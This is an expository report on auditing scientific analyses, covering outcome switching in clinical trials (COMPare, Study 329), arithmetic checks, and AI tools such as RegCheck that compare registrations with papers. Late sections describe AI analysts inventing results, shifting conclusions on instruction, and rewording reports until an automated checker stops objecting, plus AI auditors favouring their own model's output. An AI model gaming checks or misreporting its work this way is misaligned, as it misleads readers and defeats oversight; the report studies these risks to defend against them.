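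With the three best agents, the new coefficient had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. Falling within the interval is a lenient test, because the interval allows for variation from sampling different people. The new analyses used the same people as the originals, so two correct analyses should agree almost to the last decimal.

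Most failures came from the papers rather than the agents. Authors had left out a step or described something different from what their code did. Re-running the original code would not expose these problems, because it reproduces the published number. To check an AI analyst's work, the second AI could work from the locked plan instead of a paper's methods, which would test the plan and the code together. The second AI should be a different model from the analyst, as when testing a draft plan for ambiguity.

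None of these re-runs can detect a chance finding that was reported accurately, because that takes new data. Kohler and colleagues describe ReplicatorBench, a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents look for new data and test a published hypothesis again. In one version the agents do not have the original code, but they can read the paper and its results. An agent that knows the expected answer can choose an analysis that produces it, so it should register its plan before it retrieves the new data. If the original finding was pure luck, a test with a fixed plan has only a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the same direction. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the new study might have only a 50% chance of detecting a real effect.

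### Asking the AI to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to focus on finding ways a claim could fail. They gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded.

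| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two results conflict less than the verdicts suggest. The second agent's interval is more than twice as wide and includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis could not have ruled out the link the first agent found. An agent can get a null result by choosing an imprecise analysis.

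Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an AI-assisted analysis should come with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but an agent can run them as easily as it produced the claim. Journals could require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to use their own agents to try to refute the main conclusion.

POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues, already does part of this. It derives several predictions from a hypothesis, tests them one after another and converts each p-value into an e-value. If the hypothesis is false, an e-value averages at most 1, and the running product of the e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without raising the error rate. In comparisons, it performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took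 a fraction of the time.

POPPER works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis of the same data cannot replace an experiment. The survey cannot show whether vitamin D improves mood or whether depressed people spend less time in the sun. A trial that gave people vitamin D or a placebo at random could distinguish between these explanations. Until someone has done such an experiment, Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis.

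An agent trying to refute a claim can search as selectively as one trying to support it. The second vitamin D agent did this, and a company could use such an agent against a rival's drug. Attempts to refute a claim therefore need a plan and a log too, because one failed check picked from 200 is as weak as evidence as one success picked the same way.

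## Comparing a report with its registration

Few readers will see a run log, but the registration and the finished report are usually public, so anyone can compare them without the researchers' permission. Auditors of clinical trials have done this by hand for about twenty years.

### The procedure

Goldacre and colleagues documented the work in unusual detail, because in the COMPare project they had to defend every judgement in public. An auditor who follows their method takes these steps:

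1. **Collect the documents.** These are the report with its appendices, the protocol and the registry entry, including earlier versions.
2. **Find the version that counts.** This is the last one from before anyone could have seen the data. COMPare's team set the cut-off at the start of the trial. They looked for a protocol from before that date, or a later one with a list of changes, and used the registry entry if they found neither. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so an auditor can go back past later edits.
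3. **List the outcomes.** Each one gets a row with its measurement, its time point and whether it is primary or secondary.
4. **Search the report for each outcome.** The wording often differs, and some results appear only in the running text. COMPare's team knew of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. Both times they had overlooked a result that the authors gave in the text under another name.
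5. **Classify it.** The authors may have reported the outcome as planned, left it out or changed it. The auditor also lists any outcomes that the authors added.
6. **Look for a declaration.** If the authors openly stated a change, COMPare's team counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason.
7. **Check the work.** In COMPare, a second researcher verified each trial and a senior academic then repeated the whole extraction.

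Changed outcomes are the hardest to classify. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) gives the example of a trial of focused ultrasound for tremor. The registered primary outcome was a safety measure, the severity of complications at the time of the procedure. The published primary outcome was a measure of benefit, the improvement in hand tremor after three months, which came from a scale that the researchers had registered as secondary. That counts as three discrepancies: an omitted primary outcome, a promoted secondary outcome and a new time point.

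In the other example, the researchers registered visual acuity at 6 months but published the share of people who became short-sighted within 3 years. The coders recorded a change of timing. An auditor could reasonably also record a change of measurement, because visual acuity is how sharply someone sees, while the paper defined short sight by the eye's focusing error. Two careful auditors may therefore count different numbers of discrepancies in the same trial, so it is safer to compare the number of trials with any discrepancy than the total number of discrepancies.

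### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1998, the drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression. Twelve centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 patients to paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results of the trial, Study 329, in 2001. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents" (quoted in *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*).

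In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) went back to the company's protocol and the patients' data. The protocol listed two primary and six secondary outcomes, not counting a search for predictors of response.

| Outcome in the protocol | Rank | Result in the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total score on the Hamilton depression scale | Primary | Fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20) |
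| Share of patients whose Hamilton score at least halved or ended at 8 or below | Primary | No significant difference |
| Depression items of a diagnostic interview | Secondary | No significant difference |
| Clinician's overall impression | Secondary | No significant difference |
| Everyday independence | Secondary | No significant difference |
| Self-perception | Secondary | No significant difference |
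| Impact of the illness on daily life | Secondary | No significant difference |
| Relapse among patients who had responded | Secondary | 49% on paroxetine, 41% on imipramine and 35% on placebo (p = 0.44) |

Paroxetine beat placebo by 1.6 points on the Hamilton scale. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

The 2001 paper also listed eight outcomes, but four of them were not in the protocol, so it omitted at least half of the planned outcomes. Keller and colleagues reported significant results only for the four added outcomes. According to the paper's abstract, these were a final Hamilton score of 8 or below, the depressed-mood items of two scales, and a clinician's rating of "much" or "very much" improved.

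The first of these could easily mislead an auditor. The protocol counted patients as responders if their score halved or ended at 8 or below, and the added outcome kept only the second condition. Both use the same scale and cut-off, so someone skimming for "Hamilton" and "8" might mark the protocol's outcome as reported.

The company's internal report on the trial made 112 comparisons, testing each of the two drugs against placebo on 28 variables with two ways of handling missing data. The paper contained 16. If the 28 variables were independent, a useless drug would have about a 51% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one. The variables overlapped heavily because many measured the same symptoms. This overlap lowers that chance, but it also makes the four favourable results much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

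Keller and colleagues also skipped a step in the planned analysis. The protocol allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if an overall test first found a significant difference among the three groups. The paper gave the pairwise results without mentioning the overall test. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is necessary, and they printed the pairwise results in an appendix. But the company itself had chosen to require the test, and an audit that covered only the list of outcomes would have missed its omission.

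GSK defended the four outcomes by saying they came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone broke the blind. If so, the results could not have influenced the choice. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it. The company had amended the protocol twice for other reasons without adding these outcomes, and it had not submitted them to the ethics board. An audit should give no weight to an analysis plan that nobody can produce.

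The efficacy figures in the re-analysis matched those in the company's internal report. That report already included the four added outcomes and left out the overall test, so neither fault originated in the journal article. Readers of the article could not have discovered either fault in 2001 because the protocol was not public. Like the re-analysis, *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion* found negative results on all eight planned outcomes, using documents that emerged in litigation.

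The findings on harm depended more on judgement. The protocol did not specify a dictionary for coding side effects, and the company used one in which suicidal events were coded as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events without knowing who had taken which drug and found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine. They ran no statistical tests on harms and could examine the original forms of only 93 patients. They disclose that two of them had worked against the company in lawsuits over the drug. That is a reason for caution about the recoding, but not about the efficacy results, which match the company's own.

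GSK replied that the 2001 article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading article. The journal took no action on the paper until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). The notice, which came three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher, did not explain the concerns. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal's own review was still open at the time (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

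### COMPare's six weeks of trials

Study 329 is an extreme case. For COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues audited more ordinary trials, all 67 that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. Each audit took between one and seven hours. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and wrote to the journal about each one within its deadline for letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Secondary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared added outcomes per trial | Letters published |
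|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The percentages for the *BMJ* and *Annals* are based on very few trials. The *New England Journal* did best on primary outcomes, with 27 of 28 reported correctly, so its refusal to print any letters was not an attempt to hide the worst record. Most of its discrepancies were in secondary outcomes, which matter less for a trial's main conclusion.

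The 87% figure overstates the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. More seriously, thirteen trials (19%) failed to report a primary outcome at all. Authors also added 365 outcomes without saying so, and declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

The *BMJ* and *Annals* put the letters online at once. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish them, and as long as 257, although it gives readers only two weeks to submit a letter. Most readers of a new trial read it in its first months, so they would have missed the letter. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, from the *BMJ*.

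### What editors and authors objected

The editors of *Annals* made the best argument against COMPare. In their experience, planned outcomes and methods often turn out to be poor or wrong, and prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They are right that researchers sometimes need to change an outcome. One team had good reason to drop a blood test for liver fat, because the samples had broken down, but readers learned about the change only from the team's reply to COMPare's letter. The CONSORT guideline on trial reports allows any change that the authors declare and explain, and COMPare's team had already counted declared changes as correct, so the editors were defending a practice that COMPare had not criticized.

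Several editors and authors argued that COMPare should have used trial protocols, because registry entries are often vague or out of date. COMPare's team preferred protocols too, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one from before the trial began, and none of the five in *Annals* did. One *Annals* paper included a statement that its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement and later began to require that every trial's protocol be published with the paper, a change it said it had already planned.

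If the registry and the protocol list different outcomes on the same date, the authors can choose between them after seeing the results. An auditor should record that conflict as a finding instead of picking the more convenient document. Three teams erred by not declaring in their paper that the outcomes had changed. They conceded that they should have updated the registry afterwards to match the paper, but that would only have made the change harder to spot.

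The totals don't support the argument, made by both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA*, that they lacked space to print every outcome. Authors left out 367 of their 818 planned secondary outcomes but added 365 undeclared ones, so they had room for nearly as many results as they omitted. Online appendices also have no such limit, and COMPare's team accepted results that appeared there.

The *New England Journal* also pointed out, in letters that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published online, that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. But this can take up to seven hours for one paper, and few doctors will spend that long. The journal's editors sent the same reply to four later letters, saying that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that called for correction.

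That reply raises a fair question, which other editors and authors also raised, about whether every switch matters. Many switches would not change a trial's main result. Goldacre and colleagues answer that a relaxed attitude to harmless switches makes it easier to get away with harmful ones. More practically, readers can judge whether a switch matters only if they know about it, and the paper could disclose it in one sentence.

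Some objections concerned how COMPare counted outcomes. Its team treated each time point as a separate outcome, so it recorded 21 undeclared additions for a *BMJ* trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The trial's researchers complained that this exaggerated the problem. It does overstate the number of decisions they made, since they probably decided once to print the whole table. But time points need checking, because a drug may look best at one visit out of six.

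Other objections were mistaken. *Annals* told readers that COMPare looked for exact word matches, which it did not. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's audit of a hepatitis C trial, and Goldacre and colleagues found that none of the six was an error. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

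Authors engaged more than editors did. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, but Goldacre and colleagues report in a companion paper that nearly all the replies contained errors about the rules. Editors' attitudes may affect whether authors reply. After the *Annals* editors posted comments saying that COMPare's points did not merit a response, no *Annals* author answered the concerns about their outcomes. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage anyone.

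### How common discrepancies are

COMPare covered only six weeks at five journals, but larger collections found similar results. The TARG Meta-Research Group combined 70 audits of 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The median of 31% in the 2015 systematic review and the 35% in Cristea's 2024 sample both fall in that range. For secondary outcomes, 22 audits gave a range of 50% to 75%.

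The results of individual audits vary much more than the averages suggest. TARG's team estimate that a new audit could find a primary-outcome discrepancy in between 10% and 68% of studies. Auditors use different definitions and examine different fields, so a single figure for one journal or company means little unless it is compared with figures from audits that used the same method.

Authors may also have disclosed a discrepancy, and it may not reflect bias. Of the 89 audits that TARG's team reviewed, 57 did not give the number of disclosed discrepancies, and 35 did not state which version of the registration they used. The better evidence of bias comes from eight studies in the 2015 review that checked whether switching affected statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because auditors often could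 not see the results that authors had left out.

Peer reviewers could catch these discrepancies before publication, but the survey of economists by Imai's team showed that many never look. Sending them the information may not be enough. TARG's review mentions a trial, published in 2022, in which giving peer reviewers at medical journals details of each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. Reviewers have many other things to assess, and none had been assigned to check for discrepancies. Another team has since tested whether it is feasible to give one reviewer that task.

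### Checking whether the numbers are possible

A report can match its registration perfectly and still contain false numbers. Jané and Mvududu (2026) describe their project Audit Clinical Evidence in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*. They check whether a trial's published results could be true, check registrations and ethics documents, and use software to look for duplicated images.

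One of their tools, GRIM, needs only arithmetic. Each patient's score on a depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 is a whole number, so the mean score of 20 patients must be a multiple of 0.05. A paper that reports a mean of 12.33 for 20 patients therefore contains an error. A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations in the same way.

The first audit covered three papers from 2019 on exercise for depression in people with heart failure. They appear to describe overlapping parts of one trial, but they give three different ethics approval numbers and don't cite one another. Seven of nine pairs of means and standard deviations failed the arithmetic tests. The apparent benefit was about 3 standard deviations, roughly twelve times the effect that Turner and colleagues found for newer antidepressants in the FDA's files. Seventeen meta-analyses and reviews had cited the results.

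The second audit traced an error in a small trial of resistance training in older adults, which had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so with about 16 patients per group it is about a quarter of the standard deviation. Anyone who relies on the wrong label will overestimate the benefit about fourfold. Of 24 meta-analyses that gave an effect for this trial, 19 used an inflated value.

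These are the founders' own accounts, and two audits of trials that already looked suspicious cannot show how common such errors are. But the methods are open, so others can repeat the calculations.

The same arithmetic is worth running on an AI analyst's report, since AI analysts have occasionally invented results. It will catch numbers that an AI made up one at a time, but not means that it calculated from a whole set of simulated patients, because those means would be consistent with one another. To detect simulated data, the auditor has to use the run log to trace each number to the data file.

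### Auditing an AI analyst's report

The procedure for human trials carries over with two changes. The first is that when an AI analyses existing data, the cut-off is the date the AI gained access to the data instead of the start of the study. The auditor takes this date from the custodian's records and uses the last plan from before it.

The second change is to add a row for the conclusion. COMPare's method checks only outcomes, so it would pass a paper that accurately reported a failed primary outcome and then called the drug effective. This gap matters more with AI analysts, because an instruction can reverse their conclusions while barely changing their estimates, as happened with Claude Code in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues.

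Suppose an AI analyst reports on the depression trial from the earlier sections, whose plan also listed sleep quality as a secondary outcome. The audit sheet might look like this:

| Item | Registered plan | AI's report | Classification | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Change in depression score at week 8 | 1.8 points in the drug's favour, p = 0.07 | As planned | Not needed |
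| Secondary outcome | Sleep quality at week 8 | Absent | Missing | No |
| Further outcome | None | Share of patients whose score halved by week 12 | Added | Yes, labelled exploratory |
| Conclusion | "Benefit shown" if p is below 0.05, otherwise "benefit not shown" | "A promising improvement in symptoms" | Changed | No |

The primary outcome is correct in every detail, and the added outcome is properly labelled. The fault in the last row is the most serious because many readers will remember only the conclusion.

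To fill in that row, the auditor should apply the registered rule to the reported numbers before reading the AI's conclusion, since a fluent argument can make a near miss sound like a success. The auditor should then check the title, abstract and discussion separately against that verdict, because a paper can have a careful results section and still recommend the drug in its abstract, as happened with some of the antidepressant trials.

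If the plan has no decision rule, the auditor should write "no rule registered" and treat the conclusion as the analyst's opinion. The protocol for Study 329, for example, had two primary outcomes but no explicit statistical hypotheses, so an auditor could not have known what conclusion the protocol required if one outcome had succeeded and the other failed. Both failed, so neither supported calling the drug "effective."

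An AI analyst also has less excuse than a human team for leaving out a registered outcome. It can report every one in an appendix with almost no extra work, so any omission needs a specific reason, such as spoiled blood samples.

### Making someone answer

COMPare's team were polite, shared all their data and were almost always right on the facts, but their 58 letters to journals led to one correction to a trial's outcomes. They had planned to continue beyond six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejections. Apparently it took a lawsuit to get a first notice attached to Study 329. Better audits would not have changed either result, because the journals could ignore them without consequence.

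The FDA's formal notices to sponsors with missing results worked much better, even without fines. The notices named a responsible party, set a deadline and were public. Audit Clinical Evidence also uses publicity. It publishes every report and logs its correspondence with the journal until the journal makes a decision, so readers can at least see when a journal refuses to answer. It is too early to know whether this will produce more corrections than COMPare did.

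Discrepancies between a report and its registration are easiest to resolve before publication. Goldacre and colleagues point out that outsiders have to be nearly certain before they accuse anyone, whereas an editor can ask the authors about an apparent discrepancy. The authors then restore the planned outcome or add a sentence declaring the change. Funders and ethics committees could also ask for a final account of how the published results compare with the approved plan.

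When an AI analyst writes the report, the person named on the registration should answer each row of the audit sheet. The AI can draft the replies, but that person should check each one against the run log and sign it. A journal, regulator or funder that wants the audit to matter has to withhold acceptance, approval or payment until every row has an answer.

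## Using AI to make the comparison

COMPare's team took between one and seven hours to audit a trial by hand, and few people volunteer for the work. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. An AI system can read the registration and the paper in minutes and costs little to run. It will find most discrepancies but also make enough mistakes that a person has to check its findings before anyone acts on them.

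### How RegCheck works

RegCheck is a free, open-source tool from the University of Bern that compares a registration with the finished paper. It works in six stages:

1. **Ingestion.** The user supplies the paper and the registration, which can be an uploaded file, an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov or a link to the Open Science Framework.
2. **Extraction.** Conventional software turns both documents into plain text and removes parts such as the reference list.
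3. **Embedding.** The software cuts the texts into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. **Definition.** The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size, the hypotheses or the primary outcome. RegCheck suggests defaults for each discipline, and users can add their own.
5. **Analysis.** For each item, the software retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the item's description. A language model reads these excerpts and judges whether the two documents agree.
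6. **Reporting.** The report quotes both documents, gives the model's verdict and reasons, and flags missing information.

Suppose an editor runs the depression trial through RegCheck. In the registration, the primary outcome is the change in depression score at week 8, but the paper's main result is the share of patients whose score halved by week 12. The report would show the two sentences side by side with a verdict that they differ. The editor could then search the paper for the quoted words and see whether the authors had explained why the outcome changed.

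The quotations are copied directly from the documents, so the language model cannot invent them. But the search can retrieve the wrong passage. If the authors declared the change in a footnote that the search missed, the model would probably label it undeclared. RegCheck also compares only what the user selects, so an editor who asks about the sample size and the primary outcome will not learn that three secondary outcomes are missing from the paper.

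The cost of a report depends on the length of the documents and the model used. The developers' research group currently pays it for website users.

Anyone can upload the same two files to a chatbot and ask for the differences, which is probably good enough for authors checking their own draft. Cummins and colleagues explain that an editor needs something more consistent, because small changes in a prompt can change the answer. In one 2023 experiment, adding or removing a colon in the answer format changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. When a chatbot answers several questions in one reply, an early mistake can also influence the later answers. Chatbot companies may train their models on uploaded files, which is a problem for a confidential manuscript. RegCheck can avoid this problem by running entirely on the user's own computer.

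### RegCheck's missing error rate

By July 2026 the developers had not yet published an error rate for RegCheck. They say it is generally very accurate in their own use and has often caught deviations their team had missed, such as small differences in the numerical criteria for joining a study. They also warn users to verify everything.

RegCheck is hard to validate because researchers disagree about what counts as a deviation. Its developers therefore plan to test whether it agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with one another. This is a sensible target, but a tool could reach it by missing the same deviations that people miss. The developers also plan to generate artificial registrations and papers with known inconsistencies, so that they have correct answers to score against. These texts may read more like a language model's output than like real papers.

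Some organisations are going ahead before the results are in. According to *Bern-Based AI Tool for more reliable research*, in the university's magazine uniAKTUELL, RegCheck will become part of INSPECT-SR, a tool for judging the trials that go into Cochrane reviews. These reviews combine all the studies on a medical question, and doctors rely on them. Cochrane's authors are already supposed to compare each trial with its registration, but rarely do because it takes so long.

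The developers argue that even an imperfect tool would help, because checking a finished report is much quicker than writing one. This is convincing when the tool flags a problem, which gives the user a reason to look, but less so when every line is marked "consistent", because a busy reviewer will probably not open the documents. The most important figure for Cochrane to measure is therefore the share of real deviations that RegCheck marks "consistent".

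RegCheck does not yet compare a paper with its analysis code. In September 2026, Cummins's website for the tool, *RegCheck* (2026), listed that feature as coming soon. The comparison would be particularly useful for checking AI analysts' work, because their code may differ from what their reports describe.

### Changed outcomes in 27,227 trials

Automation lets researchers examine far more trials than they could read themselves. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to compare each trial's registry entry from the start of the trial with its final version. They did this for 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs, all registered in advance and started between 2008 and 2022. The primary outcomes had changed in 11,078 trials (40.7%).

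| Change to the primary outcomes | Trials | Share of all trials | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome added | 3,850 | 14.1% | 0.88 |
| Outcome removed | 3,123 | 11.5% | 0.81 |
| Outcome substantially modified | 9,105 | 33.4% | 0.67 |

Some trials had more than one kind of change. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines sensitivity (the share of real changes that the model found) with positive predictive value (the share of its flags that were correct). The scores are approximate because the team calculated them from 100 hand-labelled records.

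The model did worst on modifications, which were also the most common change. An F1 score of 0.67 could mean that it missed a third of the real modifications and that a third of its flags were false. These errors would cancel out, leaving the 33.4% total about right, but some 3,000 of the 9,105 flagged trials would be flagged wrongly. If the errors were not balanced, the total would be wrong too. Results like these are more useful for following trends, such as the fall in changes over time that Bulovic's team found, than for accusing any one sponsor.

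Even a correct flag does not prove that anyone switched an outcome. Suppose the sponsor of the depression trial edits its entry in the third month, replacing "weeks 6 to 8" with "week 8" while everyone is still blind to the treatment groups. Another sponsor replaces one depression scale with another a week after unblinding. Both changes count as modified outcomes, but only the second sponsor could have been influenced by the results. An auditor can compare the date of a change with the date of unblinding, but also has to read the paper, which may report the original outcome or disclose the change.

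An unchanged entry proves just as little, because authors can switch outcomes in the paper without updating the registry. One of the study's main findings was that 47.7% of trials with industry funding had changed outcomes, compared with 32.9% of the others, and this problem makes that difference harder to interpret. Companies may switch outcomes more often, but the difference could also arise because they employ people to keep registry entries up to date, while a hospital doctor might forget.

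### How many mistakes to expect in one audit

In *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2025), Ying, Vorland and colleagues used three OpenAI models to check whether outcomes had changed between each trial's original registration and the results later posted in the registry. They took the answer that at least two models gave. In a test on 150 trials, the system was 99.8% accurate at matching outcomes between the two versions, but less accurate at judging whether each element of an outcome had changed.

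The 150 trials had 832 matched outcomes, or about 5.5 per trial. If the measured accuracies apply to every outcome, a typical audit would contain these errors:

| Element | Accuracy | Wrong judgements per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 87.9% | 0.67 |
| Metric | 88.1% | 0.66 |
| Method of aggregation, such as a mean or a percentage | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| Cutoff | 94.5% | 0.31 |
| Time point | 94.8% | 0.29 |
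| All five | | 2.6 |

An audit of one trial involves about 28 judgements, of which 2.6 would be wrong on average. If the errors were independent, only about 1 audit in 16 would contain none. Errors probably cluster in badly written entries, so more audits would be error-free. But even an audit of a single outcome would have about a 40% chance of at least one error. Anyone planning to write to a journal about a flag should check it first.

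These were preliminary figures. The final study, *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026), reports accuracies of 88.1% to 97.2% for the five elements, or between 1.3 and 2.8 wrong judgements per trial. The system found 96.1% of the missing outcomes and 97.9% of the outcomes that sponsors had added. Human raters agreed with each other on only 80% to 96% of judgements about individual elements, so one person working alone might not do much better.

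The system also detected 97% of the outcomes that had changed in any way, and 95% of its flags were correct. The 95% figure depends on how common changes are, and in these trials 689 of the 821 matched outcomes had changed. The rounded figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 35 of the 132 unchanged outcomes, or roughly one in four. If only 20 outcomes in 100 had changed, the same error rates would produce about 19 correct flags and 21 false ones.

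Most changes were harmless. In about two-thirds of matched outcomes, the posted results added a variable type (continuous or categorical) that the registration had left out. Changes that altered a definition mainly affected the time point.

The final paper reports a running time of 96 seconds per trial and a cost of $0.13 to $1.80, depending on the model. A person then needed about 27 minutes to check the output, so an audit that somebody can rely on takes about half an hour in total. That is still less than COMPare's audits took, although COMPare's team also had to search whole papers.

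The accuracies may be a little too high because the raters saw one model's answers next to the registry text and may have deferred to them. But the team ran its test in January 2025, and today's models are much stronger.

The system may be most useful before a trial begins. The raters judged 87% of the original outcome definitions incomplete. The system detected 91% of these, and 98% of its warnings were correct. A sponsor who gets a warning can fix the entry before the first patient enrols, and a false alarm wastes only a minute.

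### Papers, plans and checklists

Registry entries are the easiest to compare because every outcome has its own labelled fields. A paper may spread the definition of an outcome across the methods, a table and a figure. Ying and colleagues expect that AI will need better ways to collect these pieces before it can reliably compare papers with protocols. Analysis plans are harder still because they are long and have no standard layout. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines this problem for the plans that economists register.

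Other tools check whether a trial report is complete. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, a system from June 2026, uses 119 questions based on the standard checklists for trial protocols and reports. A small language model finds the relevant sentences, and GPT-5 then answers each question from them. In a test on 100 protocols and 100 reports of the same trials, the system had an F1 score of 0.82 and agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

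*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, an earlier project, tested models on a similar task. The best model scored 0.89, and a faster one then analyzed 21,041 articles. A journal could screen every submission at that scale.

A complete report can still be unfaithful. If the depression trial's researchers swapped their primary outcome and described the new one perfectly, their report would pass a checklist. These tools are best used to check whether a report contains enough detail for an audit.

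Language models are also better at simple questions than at questions of method. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared AI with people on a checklist for observational studies, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On standard formatting items, the models agreed perfectly with all the human reviewers. On how a study handled patients who dropped out, agreement between Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer was −0.25, worse than chance. Handling drop-outs is also one of the steps where an analyst has most freedom, so a person should check that item.

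### When an AI audits an AI

Much of this work assumes a human author. When an AI wrote the report, the auditor may have the same weaknesses as the analyst, and reading the report again may not help. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each program had passed visible tests, and hidden tests then showed which were faulty. GPT-5.6-terra, an auditor from another company, read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests.

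The auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty program, eight readings would have caught about 60%, so the auditor must have kept missing many of the same programs. Extra readings also produced false alarms, and after eight readings the auditor had flagged 16.0% of the programs that passed every test.

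These were hard cases, since the obvious mistakes had already failed the visible tests. Two AI raters looked at 57 faulty programs that the first three auditors never flagged, and judged that the instructions for 44 of them had not settled what the program should do. A vague analysis plan causes the same problem.

AI auditors may also favour work written by their own model. As Dong notes, *Do LLM evaluators prefer themselves for a reason?* (2025) found that AI judges prefer their own output, which does harm when that output is wrong. Nobody has measured how much this bias affects audits of registered plans. It should matter least for narrow questions, such as whether the plan and the report give the same time point, and most for open ones, such as whether the analyst had a good reason to leave out hospital 4. A person should therefore judge the analyst's reasons.

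A third problem arises once authors know which checker a journal uses. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* predicts that standard automated checks will lead researchers to use AI in their own work, because the best way to pass will be to include robustness tests from the start. That would be an improvement. RegCheck's developers hope that authors will run it before submitting and restore any outcome they forgot to report.

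An AI analyst could also reword its report until the checker stopped objecting. If each wording of an undeclared change had a 5% chance of getting past the checker, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 wordings got through. This is p-hacking with the checker's verdict in place of the p-value. Successive wordings are unlikely to be fully independent, but an AI can write hundreds. The analyst could also keep an outcome's registered name but change its definition in an appendix that the checker's search might miss.

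### Safeguards, and the evidence for each

**Code should do the checks that code can do.** This recommendation has the clearest evidence. Dong built small research reports in which each number cited its source, then planted errors. A simple program that traced the numbers caught all 49 reports that didn't match their own results files or logs, with no false alarms. It caught none of the 25 reports in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. An AI auditor caught 23 of those, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of the 23 findings were based on faulty calculations. For an AI analyst's report, a program can trace the numbers and apply the registered decision rule, and the AI auditor can read the rest.

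**A different model should make the comparison**, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited its own scientific code, its detection rate for faulty programs was 46.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6-terra's. But Haiku was a poor auditor in general. In a test on data tables that no AI had written, it flagged 67 of 140 clean tables, and in at least 48 of them it made a false statement about the file, such as the wrong number of rows.

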